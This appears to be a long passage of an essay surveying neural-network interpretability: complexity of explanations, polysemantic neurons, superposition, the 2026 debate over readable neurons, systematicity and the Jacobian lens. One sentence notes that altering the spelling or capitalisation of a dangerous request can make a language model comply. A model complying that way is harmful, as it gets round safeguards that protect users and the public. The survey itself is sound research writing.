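Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives one way to measure the effect of interaction. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) treat one type of model as more interpretable than another if certain questions about its decisions take less computation to answer. The bank's score can illustrate these questions. An applicant with a steady income, a missed payment and a guarantor scores 0.5 and gets the loan.

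- **Minimum change required:** How few facts would have to change to reverse the decision? Just one, because without the guarantor the score would be −1.
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are? The steady income and the guarantor.
- **Checking a sufficient reason:** Does a given set of facts guarantee the decision? The steady income alone does not, because an applicant who also has a missed payment and no guarantor is below zero.
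- **Counting completions:** If the bank knows only some of the facts, how many of the possibilities for the rest lead to approval? For an applicant with a steady income, three out of four.

These questions are easy with three facts. Barceló and colleagues ask how quickly the work can grow as the model gets larger:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Single neurons | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
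| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The decision diagrams here generalize decision trees by letting branches rejoin. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For NP-complete problems, a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one as fast, and most researchers believe that none exists. For coNP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than either, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

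The minimum change is easy to find for a single neuron because each fact contributes a fixed amount. A program can rank the facts by how strongly they support the decision and change the strongest first. In a network, changing one fact can alter the effect of the others, so the ranking may be wrong after the first change.

By this measure, networks are harder to explain than decision diagrams on all four questions, and harder than single neurons on three. The fourth question, counting completions, is in the same complexity class for single neurons and networks, but a fast approximation exists only for single neurons. Barceló and colleagues also show that the minimum change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with six, if a further standard assumption holds and the weights do not have too many digits.

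These results are evidence that size alone does not determine how opaque a model is, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in opacity. They are still consistent with the hypothesis that no small model is opaque, because a computer can try every case for a small model.

These results also measure how hard an explanation is to compute, which differs from how hard it is for a person to understand. A program can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a linear model's classification of a very long film review, but that reason may be a list of thousands of words. The results also describe the worst case. To prove that a question is hard for networks, researchers construct networks that encode difficult puzzles, and a network trained on medical scans may be easier to explain than those. Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability.

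Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, help isolate the effect of interaction. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that finding a minimum change is NP-complete for an ensemble of just two linear models, although it is easy for either model alone. Their proof relies on the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

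Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding up points for facts about them, and lends only if two clerks both approve. One clerk approves applicants with at least T points, and the other approves those with at most T. Each rule is easy to read, but together they approve only applicants with exactly T points. To find out whether a refused applicant could ever qualify, the bank has to work out whether any combination of facts is worth exactly T. If there are many facts and their point values are long numbers, no known method does this quickly in every case.

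Bassan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from combining the models, not from the size of each one. It remains even if every model in the ensemble is tiny. But for ensembles with a fixed number of decision trees, four of the five kinds of explanation they study take only polynomial time, however large the trees are. Each of the hardness proofs requires either the number of models or the number of facts to grow. Interaction determines how soon size becomes a problem, but none of these proofs produces a small model that is hard to explain.

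### Finding the neurons responsible

Researchers who study the inside of a network often look for a circuit, a subset of its neurons that can reproduce some behaviour without the rest. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that finding a circuit below a given size is NP-complete if the circuit has to match the network on only one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on all inputs. The problem remains hard when the network has few layers, and when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. The paper also shows that finding a small sufficient reason is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

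An easier goal is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron whose removal would make it fail. Adolfi and colleagues give a fast method for finding such circuits for a given input, and suggest that existing automated tools, which remove one component at a time, are mostly suited to this easier task. These circuits may include many unnecessary neurons and may fail on untested inputs.

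Removing components one at a time can mislead even in a small system. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. Six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₂ ⊕ x₂, and the system combines all six with ⊕. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂.

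Suppose a researcher has reduced the system to its first three components, x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁. Removing any one of them gives wrong outputs, so all three seem essential. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves x₂, which gives the correct output. The pair x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂ also produces the correct output, though neither does so alone. A researcher who found this pair would explain the system differently from one who found x₂ alone, and both explanations would fit every test of the output.

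A person can work this out in a few minutes, because six components have only 64 subsets. The 512 neurons of the network that adds numbers on a circle have 2⁵¹² subsets, far too many to test. Nanda and colleagues nevertheless found a short description of that network, because they recognized trigonometric identities in its activations. So worst-case hardness does not rule out finding a short explanation of a particular trained network. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

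Researchers can also make their circuits more reliable. For image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues use software to prove that a circuit stays close to the full network over a continuous range of inputs. Circuits chosen by testing only a sample of inputs can stop matching the network after tiny changes to an image.

A short explanation of a large network usually leaves something out. Søgaard compares this to summarizing *The Lord of the Rings*, where a half-page summary has to omit more than a full-page one. Researchers can often remove 19 of every 20 weights from a network with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million weights would still have 50,000.

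### Are human experts any less opaque?

Where networks replace human judgement, a fair comparison has to consider how well people can explain their own decisions. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose previous patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses the condition in Eric, who sleeps badly and has bushy eyebrows. Mary may be unable to tell whether his eyebrows influenced her, because people's reports about their own reasons are often unreliable. She may also have forgotten the patients she learned the association from, which would make her training-opaque as well as inference-opaque.

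MYCIN's developers had the same difficulty with real physicians, who often could not say why a rule they followed was correct. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) observes that human minds are often opaque to one another and sometimes to themselves. It treats opacity as mainly a practical problem, in which the person responsible for a decision cannot check the steps in time and has to weigh the value of the result against the effort of checking.

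Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people, because a computer could print every step of a network's computation and developers could record its training. This is less of an advantage than it sounds, since by Søgaard's own argument nobody could make sense of a printout of billions of numbers. Being able to rerun a network with only the eyebrows changed, as with the asthma entry, is more useful, and researchers couldn't do that with Mary because she would remember Eric.

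But Mary can point to signs that other doctors know how to assess, such as the pauses in Eric's breathing. If a second doctor measures his breathing overnight and finds sleep apnoea, the diagnosis is correct even if Mary made it because of his eyebrows.

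## Do the individual neurons of a network mean anything?

Saba argues on the Communications of the ACM blog that no neural network is explainable. As part of this argument, Saba claims that the values inside a network "on their own mean nothing that can be conceptually explained". Several neurons together may represent something familiar, such as a cat's whiskers, but in Saba's view a single neuron cannot.

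Saba was replying to Browne and Swift, who had proposed explanations like this one: the network labelled a picture "building" because neuron 41435, which generally activates for hubcaps, had an activation of only 0.32, and at 0.87 the label would have been "car". The proposal works only if some neurons stand for things like hubcaps. Saba points out that countless combinations of inputs and weights could produce 0.87, but the neuron could still indicate hubcaps, just as a smoke alarm indicates smoke whatever is burning. Researchers can find out what a neuron indicates by showing the network many pictures or texts and looking for what the ones that activate the neuron most have in common.

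### Cats, cars and lipstick

Researchers often could find nothing in common among the inputs that activate a neuron. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions neuron 1929 of the image classifier ResNet50, which is highly active for lipstick and for wild boars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they seem to have several unrelated meanings. Someone who knows only that neuron 1929 is active can't tell whether the network has detected lipstick or a wild boar.

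A neuron can be polysemantic for the fairly trivial reason that the network's features don't line up with individual neurons. A surveyor can record a position as distances north and east, or as distances north-east and north-west, and both records contain the same information. Suppose one neuron measures north and another measures east, but the network's two features lie along north-east and north-west. The north neuron then responds equally to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways neurons can respond to unrelated things without a shortage of neurons.

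The nonlinear function in a network acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors features that line up with individual neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* notes that this concentrates meaning in single neurons to some extent but does not eliminate polysemantic neurons.

### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and must represent three features: cat, car and boat. It can give each feature a direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

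- cat: (0.87, 0.5)
- car: (−0.87, 0.5)
- boat: (0, −1)

The first number is the activation of neuron 1, and the second is the activation of neuron 2. Neuron 2 has an activation of 0.5 for both a cat and a car, so a researcher who studied it alone would call it polysemantic. The two neurons together still distinguish cats from cars. To read off a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. For a picture of a cat, the reading for "cat" is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1, and the reading for "car" is 0.87 × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ −0.5.

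| In the picture | Activations | Reading for cat | Reading for car | Reading for boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cat and car | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cat, car and boat | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer ignores negative readings, it reads a feature perfectly when that feature occurs alone. When two features occur together, it reads each at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. Sharing neurons therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Most features are rare; most pictures, for example, contain neither a cat nor a boat. Small networks trained on artificial data do arrange their features in triangles, pentagons and similar shapes. A larger layer, with hundreds of dimensions, has an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles, so features in these directions interfere only slightly.

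If trained networks work like this, the combination of meanings in one neuron is largely an accident. Another arrangement that worked equally well could have put cats with boats. Researchers would learn little from studying neurons one at a time, and would have to separate the features first.

### Separating features with a second network

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to do this. It converts the activations of one layer into strengths for a much longer list of features, each with its own direction. In the example, it should turn (0.87, 0.5) into a strength of 1 for cat and 0 for both car and boat. Multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding the results should give back the original activations.

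Training penalizes any difference between the original and the rebuilt activations. Different combinations of features can rebuild the same pattern. For example, cat 2, car 1 and boat 1 also add up to (0.87, 0.5). Training therefore also penalizes using many features, which favours the simpler combination. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) describes how quickly the method grew, from splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features to extracting roughly 34 million from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The substitute that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a similar idea.

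A sparse autoencoder reproduces the original network only approximately. The readable features it finds don't prove that the network uses them. It can find readable features even in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and the usual overall scores often fail to distinguish these features from learned ones.

John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, questions the assumption that each direction stands for one concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is present in the activations. If the direction stood for one concept, strengthening it should produce more of the same effect. Hewitt also trained two directions that each steer towards a different task but together steer towards an unrelated one. Because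 Hewitt trained these directions to behave this way, the results show that a direction can have several meanings, but not how often the directions in ordinary use do.

Two leading research teams have meanwhile moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Google DeepMind's team, which had reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it now chooses problems where it can measure whether its methods help. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey mostly cited urgency, since newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down and researchers need ways to detect misbehaviour now.

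### A second look at the classic evidence

Some researchers still looked for meaning in individual neurons. In 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched for over 100 features in seven language models. It found that many features shared neurons in the early layers, while some neurons in the middle layers seemed dedicated to a single feature.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, had helped to find some of that evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah discovered a circuit in Inception v1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination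 of neurons, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind.

Cammarata also has a new explanation for the neuron that responds to cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he thinks it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the neuron has one meaning, which is finer than the concepts "cat" and "car". This is close to what Smolensky meant by a subsymbol, but it contradicts Saba, since people can easily understand a V shape. However, almost any two things share some property, so finding one afterwards is weak evidence. A better test is whether other V shapes activate the neuron too.

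Cammarata's experiment with Inception v1 is more convincing. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, so a shortage of neurons cannot have been the main cause of the difficulty in the original. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network has several, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

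For language models, the evidence is less direct. Cammarata cites two studies from 2023 that found neurons almost unreadable. One rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. The other found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, Cammarata estimates that:

- about 90% of neuron poles do mainly one thing, though many of them also respond to a few closely related things;
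- about 7% do two things that are connected with each other;
- researchers cannot yet explain what the other 2% to 4% do.

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole. A neuron with one function for positive activations and an unrelated one for negative activations therefore counts as two readable poles. The older figures came from different models, tools and standards, so the change from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much clearer networks have become.

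The figure also depends on how many weak activations the audit includes. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to steam engines and stories about other voyages, which are related to the ship but distinct from it. Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on any single score, but included one partly because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which the range of inputs a neuron responds to grows by small steps during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. Its history explains the combination, but a reader who wants to know what the neuron indicates now still has to learn all the things it responds to.

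Other researchers were unconvinced. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is interesting but doesn't significantly change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron can have a clear function even if nobody has worked out how it contributes to the network's answers. Cammarata says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

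Older evidence also suggests that combinations of neurons do matter, at least in some networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components, which are directions chosen to capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible. In the image classifier AlexNet, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand.

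### Predicting when a neuron will be active

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with more systematic tests on one language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, many of the neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token. Another expert, the shared expert, runs for every token.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) first tested how many activations the model needs. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Someone interpreting a neuron may therefore be able to ignore most of its weak and miscellaneous activations. Most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its activations.

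Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by what caused them and what later parts of the network did with them. They call each group a mode. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. One exception is a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in three ways:

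- **Detection:** Another model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation:** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Switching the neuron off makes the network's predictions worse, and putting the estimates in its place repaired 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
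- **Writing new text:** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest to pass. The description "American states" would distinguish passages about Colorado from most random text, but it would miss what is special about the neuron. Simulation is harder, because the estimates have to be good enough for the rest of the network to use. A description that passes all three tests predicts what the neuron does with text it has not yet received, so it is more than a story made up to fit the examples. This is strong evidence against Saba's claim that a single neuron cannot represent anything people understand.

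### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of this work describes neurons by the inputs that activate them, but a neuron also affects what the network does next. In a transformer, every layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. When a neuron is active, it multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what these additions mean using the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an internal activation makes a model more likely to say.

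One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both when the model has to name the author of the fourth Gospel and when it has to name a well-known password-cracking tool. The answers are John and John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron contributes "John" to the answer. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention the name, so anyone relying on that description would miss what the neuron does.

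Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

Shone and Dunlap also looked at how models recall facts. Researchers usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model's recall of a fact can therefore depend on many neurons and still be interpretable.

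*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a second article, put neurons to practical use. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Examining the neurons also suggested that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Neurons would be unlikely to help with these tasks if they meant nothing individually.

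### Larger models need more neurons

The finding that a model can do without 92.2% of its activations came from one model. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models. Seventeen were dense models, which run all their neurons for every token, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, inneratom-ai allowed the loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons per token the model had to keep.

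In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold between the smallest and largest Gemma models, so the number needed for each token still rose about 20-fold:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
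| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A smaller share of active neurons means that each neuron is more selective, which should make it easier to describe. But a full account of one token from the largest Gemma model would have to cover 286,000 neurons, too many for anyone to read about even if each had a perfect description. This opacity comes from size, as Søgaard would predict.

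A narrower question may need far fewer neurons. About 100 are enough to control whether a language model makes a verb agree with its subject, for example. (Whether readable parts add up to a true account of the whole is a further question.)

The reply also corrects the original figure of 92.2%, which doesn't count the neurons in the shared expert, a part of the model that Goodfire left untouched. With those neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. If all the neurons are selected by the same criterion, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

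Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. The router tends to send each expert similar tokens, so a neuron may seem selective only because it never receives anything else. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not be true of the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

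### Superposition between layers

Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons discussed here. All the layers share the stream, so room for features is much scarcer there than within a layer of neurons. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. A method for splitting a network's weights into separate working parts has also found fewer parts in these layers than there are neurons. If the layers did many more jobs than they have neurons, one would expect the method to find more parts.

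A small artificial network seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons, which suggested that it was calculating in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces its success to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training task. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Other small networks do perform some calculations in superposition, so the result casts doubt on one example without ruling out the phenomenon.

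Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, superposition in the residual stream would make networks harder to read. In the example with three features, the directions for "cat" and "car" overlap by −0.5, so any later neuron that detects cars receives a negative signal whenever there is a cat, although this connection may have no purpose. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour. Some are large but join parts that are never active together on real text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. To work out what a network does from its weights alone, a researcher would have to separate the connections that matter from the side effects of superposition.

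### What "readable" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five criteria that researchers use to decide whether part of a network has a single meaning: it is active for a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a particular concept, it has a short description, it plays one causal role, or it cannot be split into smaller parts. A neuron can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron seems to play one causal role, since it adds the same name each time, but a password-cracking tool and a Gospel don't obviously form a coherent set of inputs.

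The measurements in the 2026 dispute also count different things:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Cammarata's 90% | Neuron poles whose activations fit one main job, in the judgement of the auditors |
| Tigges and colleagues' 2.9% rise in loss | How much the model's predictions depend on weak activations, whatever those activations mean |
| Tigges and colleagues' 95% | How often a description correctly predicts whether a neuron is active, compared with random text |
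| Tigges and colleagues' 73% | How much of a neuron's useful effect a model can reproduce from its description |
| Shone and Dunlap's 1% | Sampled cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once |
| inneratom-ai's 14,000 to 286,000 | Neurons that a Gemma 3 model needs for one token, whether or not anyone can describe them |

Results can also depend on the text researchers use. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that one purpose of studying networks is to anticipate problems, including in situations unlike the training data. Ordinary text may not reveal what a neuron does in those situations. If the researchers' sample had not mentioned tornadoes, for example, they would have described the Colorado neuron as having a single function.

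## Do language models carry out symbol-like steps inside?

Even if we could interpret every neuron in a network, its computation might not include anything like the steps of an argument. In the 1980s, critics of neural networks argued that a system without symbols inside would not only be hard to explain but also unable to think or use language as people do. Today's language models use language very well, so either the critics were wrong or the models contain something like symbols.

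### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, start from an observation about speakers. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They call this systematicity: the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Someone who had memorized English from an enormous phrase book might lack it, because a person can learn one page of a phrase book without the rest. The argument then runs as follows:

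1. Thought is systematic too. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The only explanation on offer is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, as the two sentences do.
3. The states of a neural network have no such parts. One neuron can make another more active, but it cannot be part of another in the way that a word is part of a sentence.
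4. Therefore the mind is not a neural network.

A network cannot distinguish every sentence by activating separate features for its parts, such as John as subject, loves, and Mary as object. Those three features seem enough to represent "John loves Mary", so the third premise may seem too strong. But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would activate the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because no feature indicates which woman goes with which verb. Adding a separate feature for every combination would require roughly as many features as the language has sentences.

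Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could run a symbolic program, but they say the network would then only be the machinery that runs it, and the symbols would still explain the thinking. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for anyone who wants to explain the mind with networks. A network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing symbols is not an alternative to symbolic theories.

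Smolensky rejected the third premise, which he thought was true only of networks that give each concept its own neuron. In a distributed representation, such as his example of a cup of coffee, one part of the pattern roughly means "coffee" and another roughly means "cup". The division is approximate because some features belong only to the combination. In a sentence, the context of the word "coffee" is the words around it, but in a network the context changes the pattern for coffee itself. Smolensky thought these coffee patterns were still similar enough to serve most of the purposes of a single fixed symbol.

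He admitted that many difficult problems remained. Rough parts allow a network to be systematic, but they don't explain why it must be. By contrast, a grammar that permits "John loves the girl" automatically permits "the girl loves John".

### Networks that pass the old tests

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, by Thomas Griffiths and four colleagues, reviews how well modern networks perform on abilities that once seemed to require symbols. Language models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in their training data, such as by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Even GPT-2, a model from 2019, produced sentences of which about 67% had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

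Language models are not perfectly systematic. Changing the spelling or capitalization of a dangerous request can lead a model to comply, even when the meaning stays the same. People aren't perfectly systematic either. Like language models, they let their knowledge of the world interfere when they judge whether an argument is logically valid. In some experiments on learning rules, neural networks reproduce the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do.

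Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbols describe the problem a mind or network solves, rather than the mechanism that solves it. They take this distinction from David Marr, who illustrated it with birds. Aerodynamics explains why a bird can fly, while feathers and muscles explain how. Similarly, grammar and logic may describe what a language model has learned to approximate, while the process it uses is subsymbolic. Smolensky's circuit network is a small example. Ohm's law predicts the network's answers, although the network contains no formula for the law.

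They point out that the networks show these abilities only after training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics. This fits their proposal, but it would also fit if the networks had learned to manipulate symbols internally. They accept that possibility and conclude that the old behavioural tests can't distinguish between the two explanations, so researchers have to examine what happens inside the networks.

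### From Dallas to Austin, and from A to B to A

Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku show that, given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas on the way to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento, so the step from state to capital used whichever state was supplied. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined a two-step inference with a shortcut.

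Symbols in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense must also take part in rules that ignore what the symbols mean. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looks for such rules. Suppose a model reads "blue dog blue", "cup tree cup" and then "salt moon". The next word should be "salt", because the groups follow the rule ABA, in which the third word repeats the first, whatever the words are.

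The researchers describe three stages, each carried out by a group of attention heads, the separate components of an attention layer. Heads in the early layers turn each word into a marker for its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of markers by predicting that A comes next. Later heads retrieve the word with role A in the current group. The researchers tested this account by copying the heads' outputs between prompts that followed different rules, and the model's predictions shifted accordingly.

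This is much closer to symbol processing than the Texas example is, because the middle stage works on roles rather than particular words. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network could perform this kind of operation only by implementing a symbolic machine. If the account is right, training produced a small part of such a machine without anyone designing it.

Other circuits of this type have proved fragile. Griffiths and colleagues describe one that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of its attention heads detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and others copy the remaining one. The circuit fails when the sentence structure changes slightly, whereas a person who knows who was at the store would hardly notice the change.

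### Reading words from the middle of a model

Each of those studies traced a particular task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) asked whether a model has a general format for its intermediate results. They looked for activations that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so.

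Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes its name from a table of slopes. A Jacobian records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the numbers in the residual stream at some layer, and the outputs are the numbers in the residual stream at the final layer, from which the model chooses its next token. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

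J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. They take the average over all such pairs of tokens in a thousand prompts. To read a set of activations h at that layer, they then compute

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) h ) )

J(ℓ)h estimates what the final layer would contain if these activations had their average effect. The remaining operations are the ones the model uses to choose a token. Norm rescales the numbers, W turns them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which gives a ranked list of words.

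The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one context. Suppose the score for "spider" changes with a certain activation at a slope of 0.5 in one prompt, 0.3 in another and −0.2 in a third. The average slope is 0.2, so raising the activation generally makes the model more likely to say "spider", even though it lowers the score in the third prompt.

An older method, the tuned lens, trains a similar table to predict the model's final output. It predicts the output much better than the Jacobian lens but is less useful here, because it tends to skip to the answer. On a question whose answer is "red", the tuned lens gives "red" from about 38% of the way through the layers, while the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red".

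The words on the list often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has mentioned, the list contains "ERROR". When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

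The closest example to written working comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which correctly answered 49 to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers a pupil would write on paper reached the top of the list in the same order: 21 about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns that the lens can pick out the J-space. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the residual stream, and a pattern belongs to the J-space if it combines only a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space carries meaningful content only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Before that, the lens's lists are mostly noise, and afterwards they mainly predict the next token. Even in the middle layers, the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

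It also seems to hold few separate ideas at once. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared on the lens's lists at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, many other animals soon appeared on the lens's lists, including some that came later in the text, so these entries probably stood for the whole category.

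### Swapping a spider for an ant

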